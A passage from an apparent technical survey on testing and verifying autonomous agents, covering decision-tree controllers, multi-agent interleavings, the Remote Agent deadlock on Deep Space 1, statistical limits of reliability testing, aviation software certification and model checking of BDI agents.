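Exact conversion can also start from a controller that is already safe. For some systems, software can compute a safe action for every state and store these actions in a table, which may be too large for anyone to inspect. The tool dtControl, published by Ashok and colleagues in 2020, turns such a table into a compact tree. Schilling and colleagues note that the tree keeps the table's safety guarantee because the conversion does not change any action. For the cart, an eight-row table would become a tree with one condition.

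This route avoids verifying the tree afterwards, but it requires a safe table to start from. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) observes that earlier methods for building tree controllers may need an accurate existing controller or a formal model of the environment, either of which can be hard to obtain, and may not guarantee the tree's size or quality. For many systems with complicated motion, engineers still have to train a controller first and verify it later.

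### Behaviour trees and hand-written trees

Behaviour trees add a further difficulty because they can store which tasks are finished or still running. Suppose the robot that carries a ball to a bin has a node with memory. If a person takes the ball on the way, the node still records the grasp as finished, so the robot carries on to the bin with an empty gripper. A robot that has not yet picked up the ball could be in the same place with an empty gripper, but it should go and fetch the ball. The two robots act differently in the same physical state, so a tester has to set the memory as well as the surroundings.

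A verifier has to include the memory too. A three-task sequence that stores its current task can be in any of three states, so five independent sequences of this kind can be in 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states. If the cart had a controller like this, checking all eight of its positions could involve 8 × 243 = 1,944 transitions instead of eight. A behaviour tree without memory nodes avoids this source of growth, though the actions it starts may still store their own progress.

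All of the experimental results above come from learned decision trees or ensembles, many of which were trained to imitate a neural network. The mathematical results also apply to hand-written trees, because they depend only on the tree and its environment. The failure rates are harder to generalize. A programmer can usually explain to a reviewer why each threshold was chosen, whereas a learning algorithm picks whatever numbers fit its examples. But a learned controller has often been trained over many thousands of simulated runs, while a programmer may have considered each rule separately and never worked out what happens when the rules follow one another.

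None of these studies measured how often a large hand-written tree passes a test of every leaf and then fails in use, so for hand-written trees the case rests on reasoning and small examples such as the cart. The evidence is also limited for the largest learned trees. The 769-node Pong tree has no closed-loop proof because there was no model of the game, and the researchers reported only a score for the 9,757-node tree that controls the running robot.

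## Why tests of single agents do not settle how a group behaves

Every agent and controller described so far acted alone in its environment. When several run at once, a tester can check each one thoroughly and still not know how they will behave together. Their steps can occur in many different orders, called interleavings, and a failure may depend on a rare one. A group can also fail when the timing is normal, because sensible individual rules combine badly. Engineers call this emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody can work out from any one agent's program alone.

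Work on testing agents has often left out both problems. Winikoff and Cranefield excluded parallelism from their path counts because its effects were already well known. Sudeikat, Braubach and colleagues observed in *On the Validation of Belief–Desire–Intention Agents* (2006) that the literature on testing multi-agent systems dealt mainly with individual agents.

### Counting the orders

Suppose two agents each carry out l steps. Each agent's own steps stay in sequence, but the other agent's steps can fall anywhere among them. A joint run has 2l positions, and choosing which l of them belong to one agent fixes the whole order. The number of orders for two agents, and then for n agents, is

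```
two agents:  (2l)! / (l! × l!)
n agents:    (n × l)! / (l!)^n
```

| Steps per agent | Orders with two agents | Orders with three agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 90 |
| 5 | 252 | 756,756 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 5,550,996,791,340 |

If each agent takes ten steps, adding a third agent multiplies the number of possible orders of steps by about 30 million. These figures assume each agent's path is fixed. The go-home agent has 165 possible runs, so two such agents have 165 × 165 = 27,225 combinations of runs, each with its own set of orders.

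The number of possible orders only partly explains why tests miss a harmful one. Suppose two agents take ten steps each, and the program fails only if agent B's fifth step falls between agent A's fifth and sixth. That happens in 31,752 of the 184,756 possible orders, or about 17%. If all orders were equally likely, ten test runs would have an 85% chance of exposing the fault.

In practice some orders are much more likely than others, because the order depends on how long each step takes and how the computer divides its time between the agents. If A's two steps are ten microseconds apart and B's step can come at any moment within a second, one run in 100,000 fails, and 3,000 test runs have a 97% chance of missing the fault. Repeating the test may not help at all, because on one computer with one workload B's step may always come late, so that the harmful order never occurs until someone moves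 the program to a different machine.

Many orders lead to the same result, so fewer need checking. If each agent is updating its own private notes, for example, it doesn't matter which goes first. Suppose only one of each agent's ten steps touches anything that another agent can read or change. With two agents, only the order of those two steps matters, so the 184,756 orders fall into two groups. With three agents, more than five trillion orders fall into 3! = 6 groups. If each agent has two shared steps, there are at most 6 groups for two agents and 90 for three, as in the top row of the table. Partial-order reduction, a technique that many model checkers use, skips orders that are equivalent to one already explored.

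The saving depends on knowing which steps are independent. A programmer can often identify these steps in two pieces of software, but robots that work close together on the same floor have few of them, because almost any movement by one can change what another senses.

### The Remote Agent

An unlucky interleaving stopped NASA's Remote Agent in space in May 1999. The Remote Agent was a program that controlled the probe Deep Space 1 without step-by-step commands from Earth. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, describe its architecture as one for highly reliable autonomous operation over long periods. It had three components:

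- The Planner and Scheduler turned mission goals into a flexible plan of activities.
- The Executive carried out the plan by commanding the spacecraft's systems, and ran many tasks at once.
- Livingstone monitored the spacecraft, diagnosed failures and suggested recoveries to the Executive.

The Remote Agent's failure was a concurrency fault inside one agent system, not a group of agents. It is therefore evidence about interleaving, but not directly about how BDI agents choose plans. The Remote Agent's Executive broke goals into subgoals, as BDI programs do, but the Remote Agent was not a BDI program.

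Two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had used the model checker SPIN to analyse the part of the Executive that stopped tasks from interfering with each other. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes both that analysis and the later failure. In the Executive, a task that needed the camera on, for example, had to record that need in a lock table so that no other task could turn the camera off. A background process, the daemon, compared the lock table with a database of what was true on the spacecraft. If a locked condition had stopped holding, the daemon interrupted the tasks that relied on it.

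The group checked two requirements. Every task had to release its locks before it ended, and every task that relied on a broken condition had to terminate. The model checker led them to five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and one only made some code run twice. In the lock error, the daemon interrupted a task just before it released a lock, so the task ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against such an interruption, but not the release itself.

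The error that matters most for what happened later involved a daemon that slept when it had nothing to do. A change in the table or the database was supposed to wake it.

1. The daemon checks the lock table and finds everything consistent.
2. It looks at a counter to see whether anything has changed while it was working. Nothing has, so it decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, a condition on the spacecraft breaks and a signal goes out. The daemon is not yet waiting for signals, so it misses this one.
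4. The daemon goes to sleep and does not notice the broken condition.

The group proposed putting the check and the wait inside a critical section, which is code during which no other process can run. The Remote Agent's programmers said the analysis had found errors that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise.

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. It had achieved 70% of the experiment's objectives by 7 a.m. the next day, when the ground team noticed a problem. SpaceDaily reported that the first sign was that the Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine as expected. The Executive had stopped issuing commands, while the rest of the Remote Agent and the spacecraft were working normally.

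Two concurrent threads in the software deadlocked, meaning that each was waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The first thread ran a loop in which it checked whether a certain event had occurred, waited for it if it had not, and then sent a signal to the second thread. The second thread needed that signal before it could produce the event again. In flight, the event arrived after the first thread's check but before its wait, so the first thread missed it and waited for another, while the second thread waited for the first thread's signal.

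The group had found this same mistake in the daemon in 1997. Their analysis did not catch this later instance because programmers wrote the affected code after the analysis ended. The analysis was also only a trial of the method, and the group was neither assigned nor staffed to check the whole Executive.

Extensive testing missed the deadlock. The developers tested normal scenarios first, then variations on them. They found between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months, most of them on simple simulators that were fast and easy to book. The most realistic test equipment was in heavy demand and ran only in real time, so they used it just for normal scenarios and some tests of performance and timing. The fault did not appear in over 300 hours of testing on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's flight testbed. McHale, in a report for *Military & Aerospace Electronics*, quotes Nicola Muscettola of the experiment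 team as saying that it had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground.

Three thousand clean runs give 95% confidence that fewer than about one run in a thousand fails, but only if the runs resemble the flight. Havelund and colleagues explain that nobody controls the interleaving of concurrent tasks during an ordinary test, and that it is very sensitive to the operating system and other running programs. The ground runs therefore sampled the orders that were common on the ground. NASA also held the Remote Agent to a lower testing standard than regular flight software, because it was an experiment that a single command could switch off. A higher standard would have required more tests, but not necessarily tests with different timing.

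The experiment team used the Executive's low-level commands to collect data from the spacecraft and found the cause of the fault by late Tuesday afternoon. On Friday the Remote Agent flew a new six-hour scenario and completed the remaining objectives. The team had also written a patch, but the mission's managers chose not to send it, because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

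The Ames group, meanwhile, tried to find the fault independently over a weekend. Half of the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The other half, who weren't told where the suspected fault was, built a small model of those lines and checked it with Java PathFinder, which showed on Sunday morning that the code could deadlock there. The test was only partly blind, because the group already knew that the failure involved communication between the Planner and the Executive, and members of both halves recognised the pattern from 1997.

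### Emergent behaviour

A critical section would have prevented the Remote Agent's deadlock, because the programmers' intention was sound and only the timing was wrong. In other cases, the problem is the rule that each agent follows.

For example, two identical robots might meet head-on in a corridor with a north lane and a south lane. Each follows the rule "if the lane ahead is blocked, switch lanes; otherwise drive on", and both decide at the same moment.

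| Lanes before | What the robots do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| both north | both switch | both south |
| both south | both switch | both north |
| one in each | both drive on | they pass |

Suppose each robot follows a rule to step aside when something blocks its lane. A tester could check the rule completely with two tests of one robot, one with a crate in its lane and one with a clear lane. The robot passes both, and it also passes a test with a second robot parked in its way. But if two moving robots that follow the rule meet in the same lane, they step aside together forever.

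A test with two moving robots may miss the problem too. If a simulator updates the robots one after the other, the first switches lanes, the second finds its own lane clear, and they pass every time. This is a simple example of a problem hidden by how a simulator divides BDI agents' reasoning into steps, which Baiardi and colleagues found in 2026 can happen.

The timing matters less at a crossroads where every vehicle gives way to the one on its right. With one, two or three vehicles waiting on different roads, at least one has nobody on its right and can go. With one on each of the four roads, every vehicle waits for its neighbour and none moves, whatever order they arrived in. The rule works in 14 of the 15 ways that one or more of the roads can be occupied, so a tester who tried every arrangement of up to three vehicles would find no fault.

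Human drivers at such a crossroads usually wave someone through. Moylan (2020), in *Never feed it after midnight*, points out that people react differently to the same conditions, which dampens the effect of a bad combination, whereas autonomous vehicles with the same software all react alike. Moylan's own example of emergent behaviour is a traffic jam, which can form when no vehicle has broken down and nothing blocks the road.

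Testing two controllers π₁ and π₂ separately does not show how they behave together, because the next state in the closed loop, h(x, π₁(x), π₂(x)), depends on both. For the robot that runs π₁, the other robot is part of the environment. A test of π₁ with a stationary crate therefore does not show how π₁ behaves with a robot that steps aside. Even a proof that π₁ is safe alongside a particular π₂ may no longer hold when someone updates π₂.

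In some systems, a test of one agent cannot produce a meaningful pass or fail. Winikoff and Cranefield give the example of ant colony optimisation, a method in which many simple simulated ants search for good routes and leave markers that attract other ants. They argue that testing a single ant gives little useful information about whether the whole system works. An ant that takes a long route may be behaving correctly, because the colony needs some ants to explore. But if several early ants happen to take the same long route, their markers can draw the rest of the colony along it, even though every ant has followed its rule.

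### What developers reported

In *Crossing the Agent Technology Chasm*, Munroe, Miller and colleagues (2006) collected the experience of companies that had built agent systems for paying customers. Winikoff and Cranefield cite this study for the remark that agent systems often yield surprises. Munroe and colleagues were more cautious, writing that such systems "may explore" unexpected behaviour. They credited the idea to an earlier writer and referred to a simulation of a cardboard-box factory by the company Eurobios, in which the agents followed if-then rules and were not BDI agents.

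In the factory simulation, the factory's owner had to choose between a customer who paid a high margin per box and one who paid less but placed a very large order. The results unexpectedly favoured dropping the high-margin customer entirely. That customer ordered only on Thursdays and wanted fast delivery, which often pushed work into the weekend and raised labour costs. The result came from the combination of order days, delivery times and machine use, and was not in any single agent's rules.

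To a tester, such a result could just as well be a bug. On another occasion, the simulated stock levels differed from the real ones because plant managers had an informal agreement with a customer to move delivery dates, and nobody had told the modellers. Telling the two cases apart required tracing what had happened. This was hard because the simulation drew live data from the company's computers and had no simple way to record it, so Eurobios could not reproduce any run exactly.

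In a project for the UK Ministry of Defence, simulated soldiers and vehicles ran on the BDI platform JACK. In the demonstration, six helicopters attacked a ground target, and the developers varied how tired the crews were and how much caffeine they had taken. Users found it hard to trace and understand the overall behaviour. Munroe and colleagues attribute this to the complicated reasoning inside each agent and the interactions between agents, and they list the explosion of possible outcomes as a problem for the next phase. A developer can trace one BDI agent's choice back to its beliefs, but in this simulation those beliefs depended on what the other agents had just done.

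Rockwell Automation used 68 agents on 23 industrial controllers to manage a scaled-down version of a warship's chilled-water system. The developers concluded that they had to simulate the whole system before running it for real, because emergent behaviour might appear and would otherwise be hard to identify. They built a software simulation and a small physical one. As the system grew, they also needed a tool to collect all the agents' messages and display them together.

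These accounts come from interviews with the companies' own experts, who had reasons to present their products well, so their admissions of difficulty are fairly credible. But the study includes no fault counts, and Rockwell's experts described emergent behaviour as a risk without giving an example. The study supports the view that developers found groups of agents hard to understand, but it does not show how often tests of single agents missed a serious fault.

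### What analysis of a whole group can establish

Some faults between agents can be found without running the agents. Sudeikat and colleagues wrote a tool for the BDI platform Jadex that compares the messages each agent declares it can send with those the others declare they can receive. In their example of a robot team mining ore on Mars, one robot confirms a find, another digs and others carry the ore home. If the confirming robot sends its reports in a form the digging robot does not accept, the tool flags the mismatch. The tool cannot determine whether the messages arrive in a workable order. The coverage standard proposed in 2026 for workflows of language-model agents has a similar limitation.

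Simulation can include the interactions if the model includes the other participants. OmniCAV, a British project that Moylan describes, built a virtual copy of a 32-kilometre loop of roads in Oxfordshire, with weather and other road users, to test a self-driving vehicle. Moylan argues that billions of miles on race tracks and straight highways would reveal nothing about safety in a city. The argument is persuasive, though Moylan works for a company that sells simulators, and the project had not finished when the paper appeared. Moylan also says that interpreting the results and ensuring that the tests are complete are unsolved problems.

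Formal analysis can give an exact answer for a model of the group. Suppose each corridor robot now tosses a coin when its lane is blocked, and switches lanes only on heads. The robots pass as soon as exactly one switches, which has a probability of one half in each round. The probability that they are still stuck after k rounds is therefore (1/2)ᵏ, or less than one in a thousand after ten. They will almost certainly pass, provided that the coin tosses are independent. If both robots run the same software and start their random-number generators from the same value, they will get the same result every time and never pass.

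For larger groups, an analyst can often save work by counting robots instead of tracking each one. If every robot in a swarm is searching, carrying or resting, twenty robots have 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) joint states. If the robots are interchangeable, only the number in each condition matters, which leaves 231 possibilities. A hundred robots have 5,151. But the model no longer includes each robot's location, so it cannot represent a crowd that blocks the way to the charger.

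*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists several analyses of swarms. Many treat each robot as a state machine that changes state with certain probabilities. For a swarm that navigates as a group, researchers estimated those probabilities and checked the model against a simulation. Such a result depends on accurate estimates, and the probabilities may change with the number of robots or the size of the area.

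Another study in the survey modelled robots that collect objects, each of which takes three robots to carry, and analysed both the individual robots and the swarm. Both levels matter because every robot can follow its rule correctly while the swarm moves nothing. For example, if the rule is to wait beside an object until enough robots arrive to carry it, a swarm of six can get stuck with two robots waiting at each of three objects.

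Checking groups of two, three and four robots does not prove anything about five, just as checking three vehicles at the crossroads did not prove anything about four. A proof for any number of agents needs an argument that does not depend on the number. The survey lists one study that proved theorems about collision avoidance for a large and changing number of vehicles, using a probabilistic approach and no software tool. For a simpler example of such an argument, suppose some robots share a narrow doorway, which starts empty, and pass a single electronic token between them. A robot may enter only while it holds the token and must leave before passing it on, so two robots can never be in the doorway at once, however many share it.

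One robot has the token at the start, and each transfer moves it from one robot to one other, so there is never a second token. Two robots can therefore never be in the doorway at once. This is an invariant, like the range of safe positions for the cart, but it holds for any number of robots as well as any length of run.

The proof does not guarantee that the robots get through, because if one breaks down while holding the token, the rest will wait forever. It also assumes that the network delivers each transfer exactly once. A duplicated message would let two robots into the doorway together, and a lost one would keep them all out. Rockwell's developers also concluded from experience that a fault-tolerant group of agents needs a network that never loses or duplicates a message, or at least notifies the sender when it cannot deliver one.

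## Why informal testing was judged inadequate where failure is very costly

How much these difficulties matter depends on how often an agent may fail. A shop might accept a robot that loses one parcel in a thousand. In civil aviation, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flying hours. Reliability researchers argued in the early 1990s that no practical amount of testing could show that a complex program meets such a target. They were writing about systems such as flight controls and reactors, not BDI agents or decision trees, but their argument is statistical and applies to any program.

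### What a series of clean tests shows

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing on every run, and no run affects another. The probability that it gets through n runs without failing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean runs can rule out any value of p that would have made this result very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the tester can rule out a given p with 95% confidence when

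```
(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3 / p
```

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 runs | 299 runs |
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 2,995 runs |
| 1 in 10,000 runs | 29,956 runs |
| 1 in 10⁹ hours | about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years |

Ten thousand clean runs are not enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, because a program with that failure rate has a 37% chance of passing them all. The developer who tried the go-home agent on a dry day, a wet day and a day with late trains had three clean runs. Even if the days had been chosen at random, those runs would have ruled out only failure rates above 63%.

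A single failure raises the number of runs needed from 29,956 to about 47,400, if the developers do not change the program. If they fix the fault, they have a new program, and the fix may have introduced a worse fault. Running many copies at once shortens the testing, but a thousand copies would still need 342 years to reach three billion hours.

### The two papers of 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered programs that control aircraft, industrial plants and nuclear reactors. In their main example, the system is allowed to fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. One copy would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. To rule out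 a higher failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three times as much running time, without any failures.

Butler and Finelli also tried to reach the target by extrapolation. A program usually fails less often as developers remove bugs, and a statistical model can project that trend. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the removal of one bug and on 0.08% after the removal of six. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to cause a failure. For the six programs in the experiment, that wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

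Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's existing beliefs and revise them as evidence comes in. For an observer with no prior belief about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

```
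t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another thousand. For an even chance of lasting another 10⁹ hours, it would need to have already run for 10⁹ hours without failing.

Littlewood and Strigini used test data from a command and control system to show that testing has diminishing returns. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, and the rest take longer and longer to appear. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

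Neither pair thought another method had made up for the limits of testing. Butler and Finelli noted that experiments cannot show whether formal verification works better than backup software at such low failure rates. Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that other writers said they had set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had argued only that every kind of evidence has a limit, which depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do.

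In 2014, the agent researchers Winikoff and Cranefield reached a related judgement based on their path counts rather than a target failure rate. They didn't think that formal methods for agents were ready for real-world use either.

### Assumptions that agents strain

The formula for clean tests assumes that every run is an independent trial. If a tester writes 100 scripts for the go-home agent and runs each one 300 times, but the agent and the simulator behave identically on every repeat, the 30,000 clean results count as only 100 trials, which rule out failure rates above 3%. Runs can also affect one another if the agent keeps its beliefs between them, because one false belief may then influence many later results.

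The formula also assumes a constant failure probability. Butler and Finelli noted that if the probability changed during a mission, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment, starting each test in a random state suited to that moment. A BDI agent's failure probability can easily change as it runs. After two failed plans, the agent may be in a different place, with different beliefs and fewer plans left. Testers would need to reproduce such states in realistic proportions.

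Those proportions can vary greatly from one place to another. Suppose the go-home agent fails on 1% of stormy evenings and never on calm ones. It would fail on one evening in 10,000 in a town where 1% of evenings are stormy, but on one in 500 in a town where 20% are. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The Remote Agent, which deadlocked in space after some 3,000 clean runs on the ground, shows that even a difference in timing can matter.

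When a controller runs in a closed loop, its actions affect which situations it meets. Records of a human driver or of an earlier version of the controller can therefore contain a different mix of situations from the one the new controller will meet. The tester has to let the new controller drive, either in a realistic simulator or in a safe place.

Finally, the software must stay the same between testing and use. A BDI agent with a fixed plan library meets this condition, since its beliefs change but its code does not. So does a learned decision tree until someone retrains it. Agents built on language models are harder to keep unchanged, because the provider may update the model without warning. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points in such an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run,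 each check would cost between $25,000 and $75,000. This is one independent researcher's calculation, and a ten-point drop is a thousand times larger than a failure rate of one in 10,000.

### Failures that a test of the goal does not show

Failure handling lets an agent achieve its goal despite a faulty plan, which helps its owner but can hide the fault from a tester. Suppose a programming error makes the go-home agent's train plan fail every time, and its owner has no bicycle. The agent still gets home whenever the bus plan works. If the bus plan fails on one evening in 1,000, a tester who checks only whether the agent got home has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 100 evenings. A log of failed plans would record the failure the first time the agent tried to catch a train, but the tester would still have to distinguish the programming error from an ordinary late train.

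An agent can also behave unsafely while achieving its goal, as the traffic agent did when it turned every light green, and it can fail without harming anybody, as when a delivery robot stops for an obstacle. The failure probabilities that Winikoff and Cranefield calculated for goal-plan trees are therefore not accident rates, which could be higher or lower. For a safety claim, p has to be the probability of harm, so the test oracle must check for harm throughout the run.

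Littlewood and Strigini suggested that analysts could make their task easier by looking only for dangerous failures instead of every departure from the requirements. This reduces the number of outcomes to examine, but not the number of failure-free tests needed to show that a dangerous failure is rare.

### What aviation rules require instead

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies failures by their effects and permits severe ones only if they are very unlikely. Its 1988 circular on demonstrating the safety of aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis*, required any failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". But the FAA said the circular's methods did not generally apply directly to software, because it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that remained after development and testing.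 For software, it referred manufacturers to DO-178A, an industry document on developing and checking aircraft software.

Littlewood and Strigini thought this left a gap. They wrote that regulators required a very low failure probability but, since nobody could prove it, would accept "some other, insufficient method of certification". They later acknowledged that some readers considered this a caricature. Others had used the same argument to defend the rules, reasoning that regulators are right not to ask for proof of a 10⁻⁹ failure rate if nobody can provide it.

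DO-178C, the 2011 edition, still emphasizes how developers work. They must write down what the software has to do, derive tests from those requirements, and record which code and tests belong to each requirement. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. If the tests miss some code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not be needed to meet any requirement.

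The more serious a failure could be, the more test coverage developers need. Where a failure could be catastrophic, they must meet modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the bicycle plan's context condition, "not raining and has a bicycle", three tests are enough: dry with a bicycle, raining with a bicycle, and dry without one.

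This scheme is hard to apply to BDI agents because their plans are input to an interpreter. Winikoff and Cranefield's pseudocode for such an interpreter contains five decisions, each with a single condition. Two runs of the go-home agent cover both outcomes of all five decisions. In one, the trains are late and the agent cycles home; in the other, all three plans fail. They achieve MC/DC for the interpreter but leave 163 of the agent's 165 possible runs untested. An assessor could also require coverage of the plan library, but MC/DC applies to one decision at a time, so, like branch coverage, it can still miss the case of the bicycle left at home.

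By contrast, tests can easily cover every branch of a learned decision tree, but the tree may be hard to link to requirements because its thresholds come from training examples and may not correspond to anything in the requirements.

Software that learns during flight has been even harder to certify. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, reported that five decades of research had not brought truly adaptive flight control into commercial use, and blamed the certification process. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, argued that standards such as DO-178B work well in conservative fields, where they can draw on long experience, but are likely to work less well where technology changes quickly.

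*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a later NASA-funded study of the problem, covers adaptive control algorithms and intelligent software that would take over high-level decisions from pilots. The second is closer to what a BDI agent does. A BDI agent that doesn't learn avoids Jacklin's problem, because developers can freeze its plan library and collect the evidence that DO-178C requires, but it is doubtful how much that evidence would prove.

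In August 2024 the FAA replaced its 1988 circular with *System Design and Analysis*. The new circular covers both the calculation of failure probabilities and development assurance, which means controlling how engineers specify, build and check a system. It is guidance, and the FAA says it will consider other ways of showing that an aircraft meets the regulations.

As one alternative, Rushby proposed a safety case, in which developers argue from evidence that their particular system is safe enough. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) likewise recommended explicit claims, on the grounds that no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions. Developers of an agent would therefore specify which harmful actions the evidence rules out, and in which environments.

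### High-consequence controls at Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US National Nuclear Security Administration, calls some of the control systems it designs "high-consequence". *Tools for Simple Yet Very High Consequence Controls* (Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues, 2017) describes these as mostly simple devices with many complicated requirements for safety, security and reliability, which it calls "always/never" requirements. A single test can disprove the claim that a device never does something, but proving the claim by testing requires covering every case.

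Armstrong and colleagues recommend formal methods for these devices because the devices are simple. One of their examples, a gate with a card reader, has only three states while the power is on. Their recommendation therefore does not show that formal methods would work on a BDI agent with a large plan library.

They also give an example in which complete testing under normal conditions misses a difference in how networks respond to internal errors. They generated networks of 20 logic elements that add two one-digit binary numbers, and kept only those that gave the right answer for all four possible inputs. They then introduced random errors into 1% of the bits. A sparsely connected network got an average of 0.10 output bits wrong, while a more densely connected one got 0.73 wrong. Similarly, testing a BDI agent only when all its actions succeed can't show how it handles failure.

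Armstrong and colleagues go further, saying that formal analysis of models of complex systems, such as a factory that makes blood pressure monitors, can find evidence of rare catastrophic failures "that mere simulation cannot provide". However, they report no results for the factory.

### What testing and other safeguards can still achieve

Many systems do not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. In the early 1990s, British guidelines for nuclear power assumed that safety-critical software would never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands. That target is demanding, but 29,956 tests without a failure can support it. If a simulated evening takes a minute, one computer can run that many in 21 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that developers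 who only follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk.

Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical tests for validating systems at its strictest safety level, but states that they can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but said that the quality of the simulator and the test oracle then becomes a greater source of doubt. If an oracle misses half of all failures, 29,956 runs with no detected failures rule out only failure rates above one in 5,000. If the oracle never checks whether the agent has its bicycle with it, no number of runs will reveal that the bicycle is missing.

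Slower systems can also be easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that reaching their target would take 1.32 years of testing for a system that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. A BDI agent that makes only occasional high-level decisions would usually benefit less, because each test would have to recreate the events that led up to the decision, and simulating them usually takes far longer than a tenth of a second.

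Prior evidence can also reduce the amount of testing needed. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior evidence counts as b extra hours of running without failure, so a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another b + t₀ hours. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, and can test for only a thousand, needs prior evidence equivalent to 999,000 hours. A developer's good record is seldom that strong. If a method has succeeded on all ten projects that used it, and the observer had no opinion beforehand, the model gives an 11/12 chance that the next project will succeed. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to remain important because claims about reliability are rarely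 certain.

Human pilots get their licences without any proof that they will always act correctly. Cofer (2012), in *Formal Methods and DO-178C*, defines certification broadly enough to include people as well as products. Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues, in *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, took requirements for a software pilot from the standards used to train human ones. Their agent had to recognise faulty equipment and recover from unusual flight attitudes, among other tasks, and they also checked its rules formally.

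A short flying test is better evidence about a person than about a program, because examiners have long experience of how people who pass such tests go on to fly. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software's behavior in one situation can't be inferred from its behavior in a similar one, as a person's can, because a tiny change in input can produce a completely different output. An error in an agent's program is also present in every aircraft that runs the program.

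The comparison with people is more useful for setting the reliability target. The figure of one failure in a billion hours applies to equipment, and nobody expects a pilot's judgement to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini observed that surgery is known to be quite failure-prone, so a moderately dependable robot surgeon would often reduce the risk. If an agent replaces a human decision-maker, it might be reasonable to set a target modest enough to check by testing, provided that someone has measured how often the human fails.

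Engineers can also add safeguards around an agent so it doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Suppose the agent commands a dangerous movement on one run in 10,000, and a separate device fails to block such a command one time in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous movement happens on only one run in 100 million. Testing the agent and the device separately would take about 60,000 tests without a failure, while testing them together would take about 300 million.

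The saving depends on the agent and its safeguard failing independently, which is hard to establish. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A safeguard that relies on the agent's own camera could fail at the same time as the agent, because a dirty lens would mislead both. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommended keeping safety functions simple and as separate as possible from the main control system. A device that only has to block a few dangerous commands may also be small enough for engineers to check every state it can reach.

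## What model checking added, and where it reached its limits

Model checking extends the idea of checking every state from small safety devices to larger programs. A NASA group used it on the Remote Agent as early as 1997. BDI agents still needed new tools because existing ones could not express what an agent believes or intends.

### Why established methods did not fit agents

A model checker looks for violations of a property, which the analyst states in a precise language, usually temporal logic. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as □ for "from now on, always" and ◇ for "now or at some later time", so □¬deadlock means that the program never deadlocks. In ordinary program checking, these operators apply to statements about the program's own state, such as the value of a variable.

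An agent's requirements often concern its reasons for acting. For example, a cruise-control agent must not accelerate while it believes the gap ahead is unsafe. An engineer could translate "believes" into a statement about the data the interpreter stores, but would have to repeat the translation for every BDI language.

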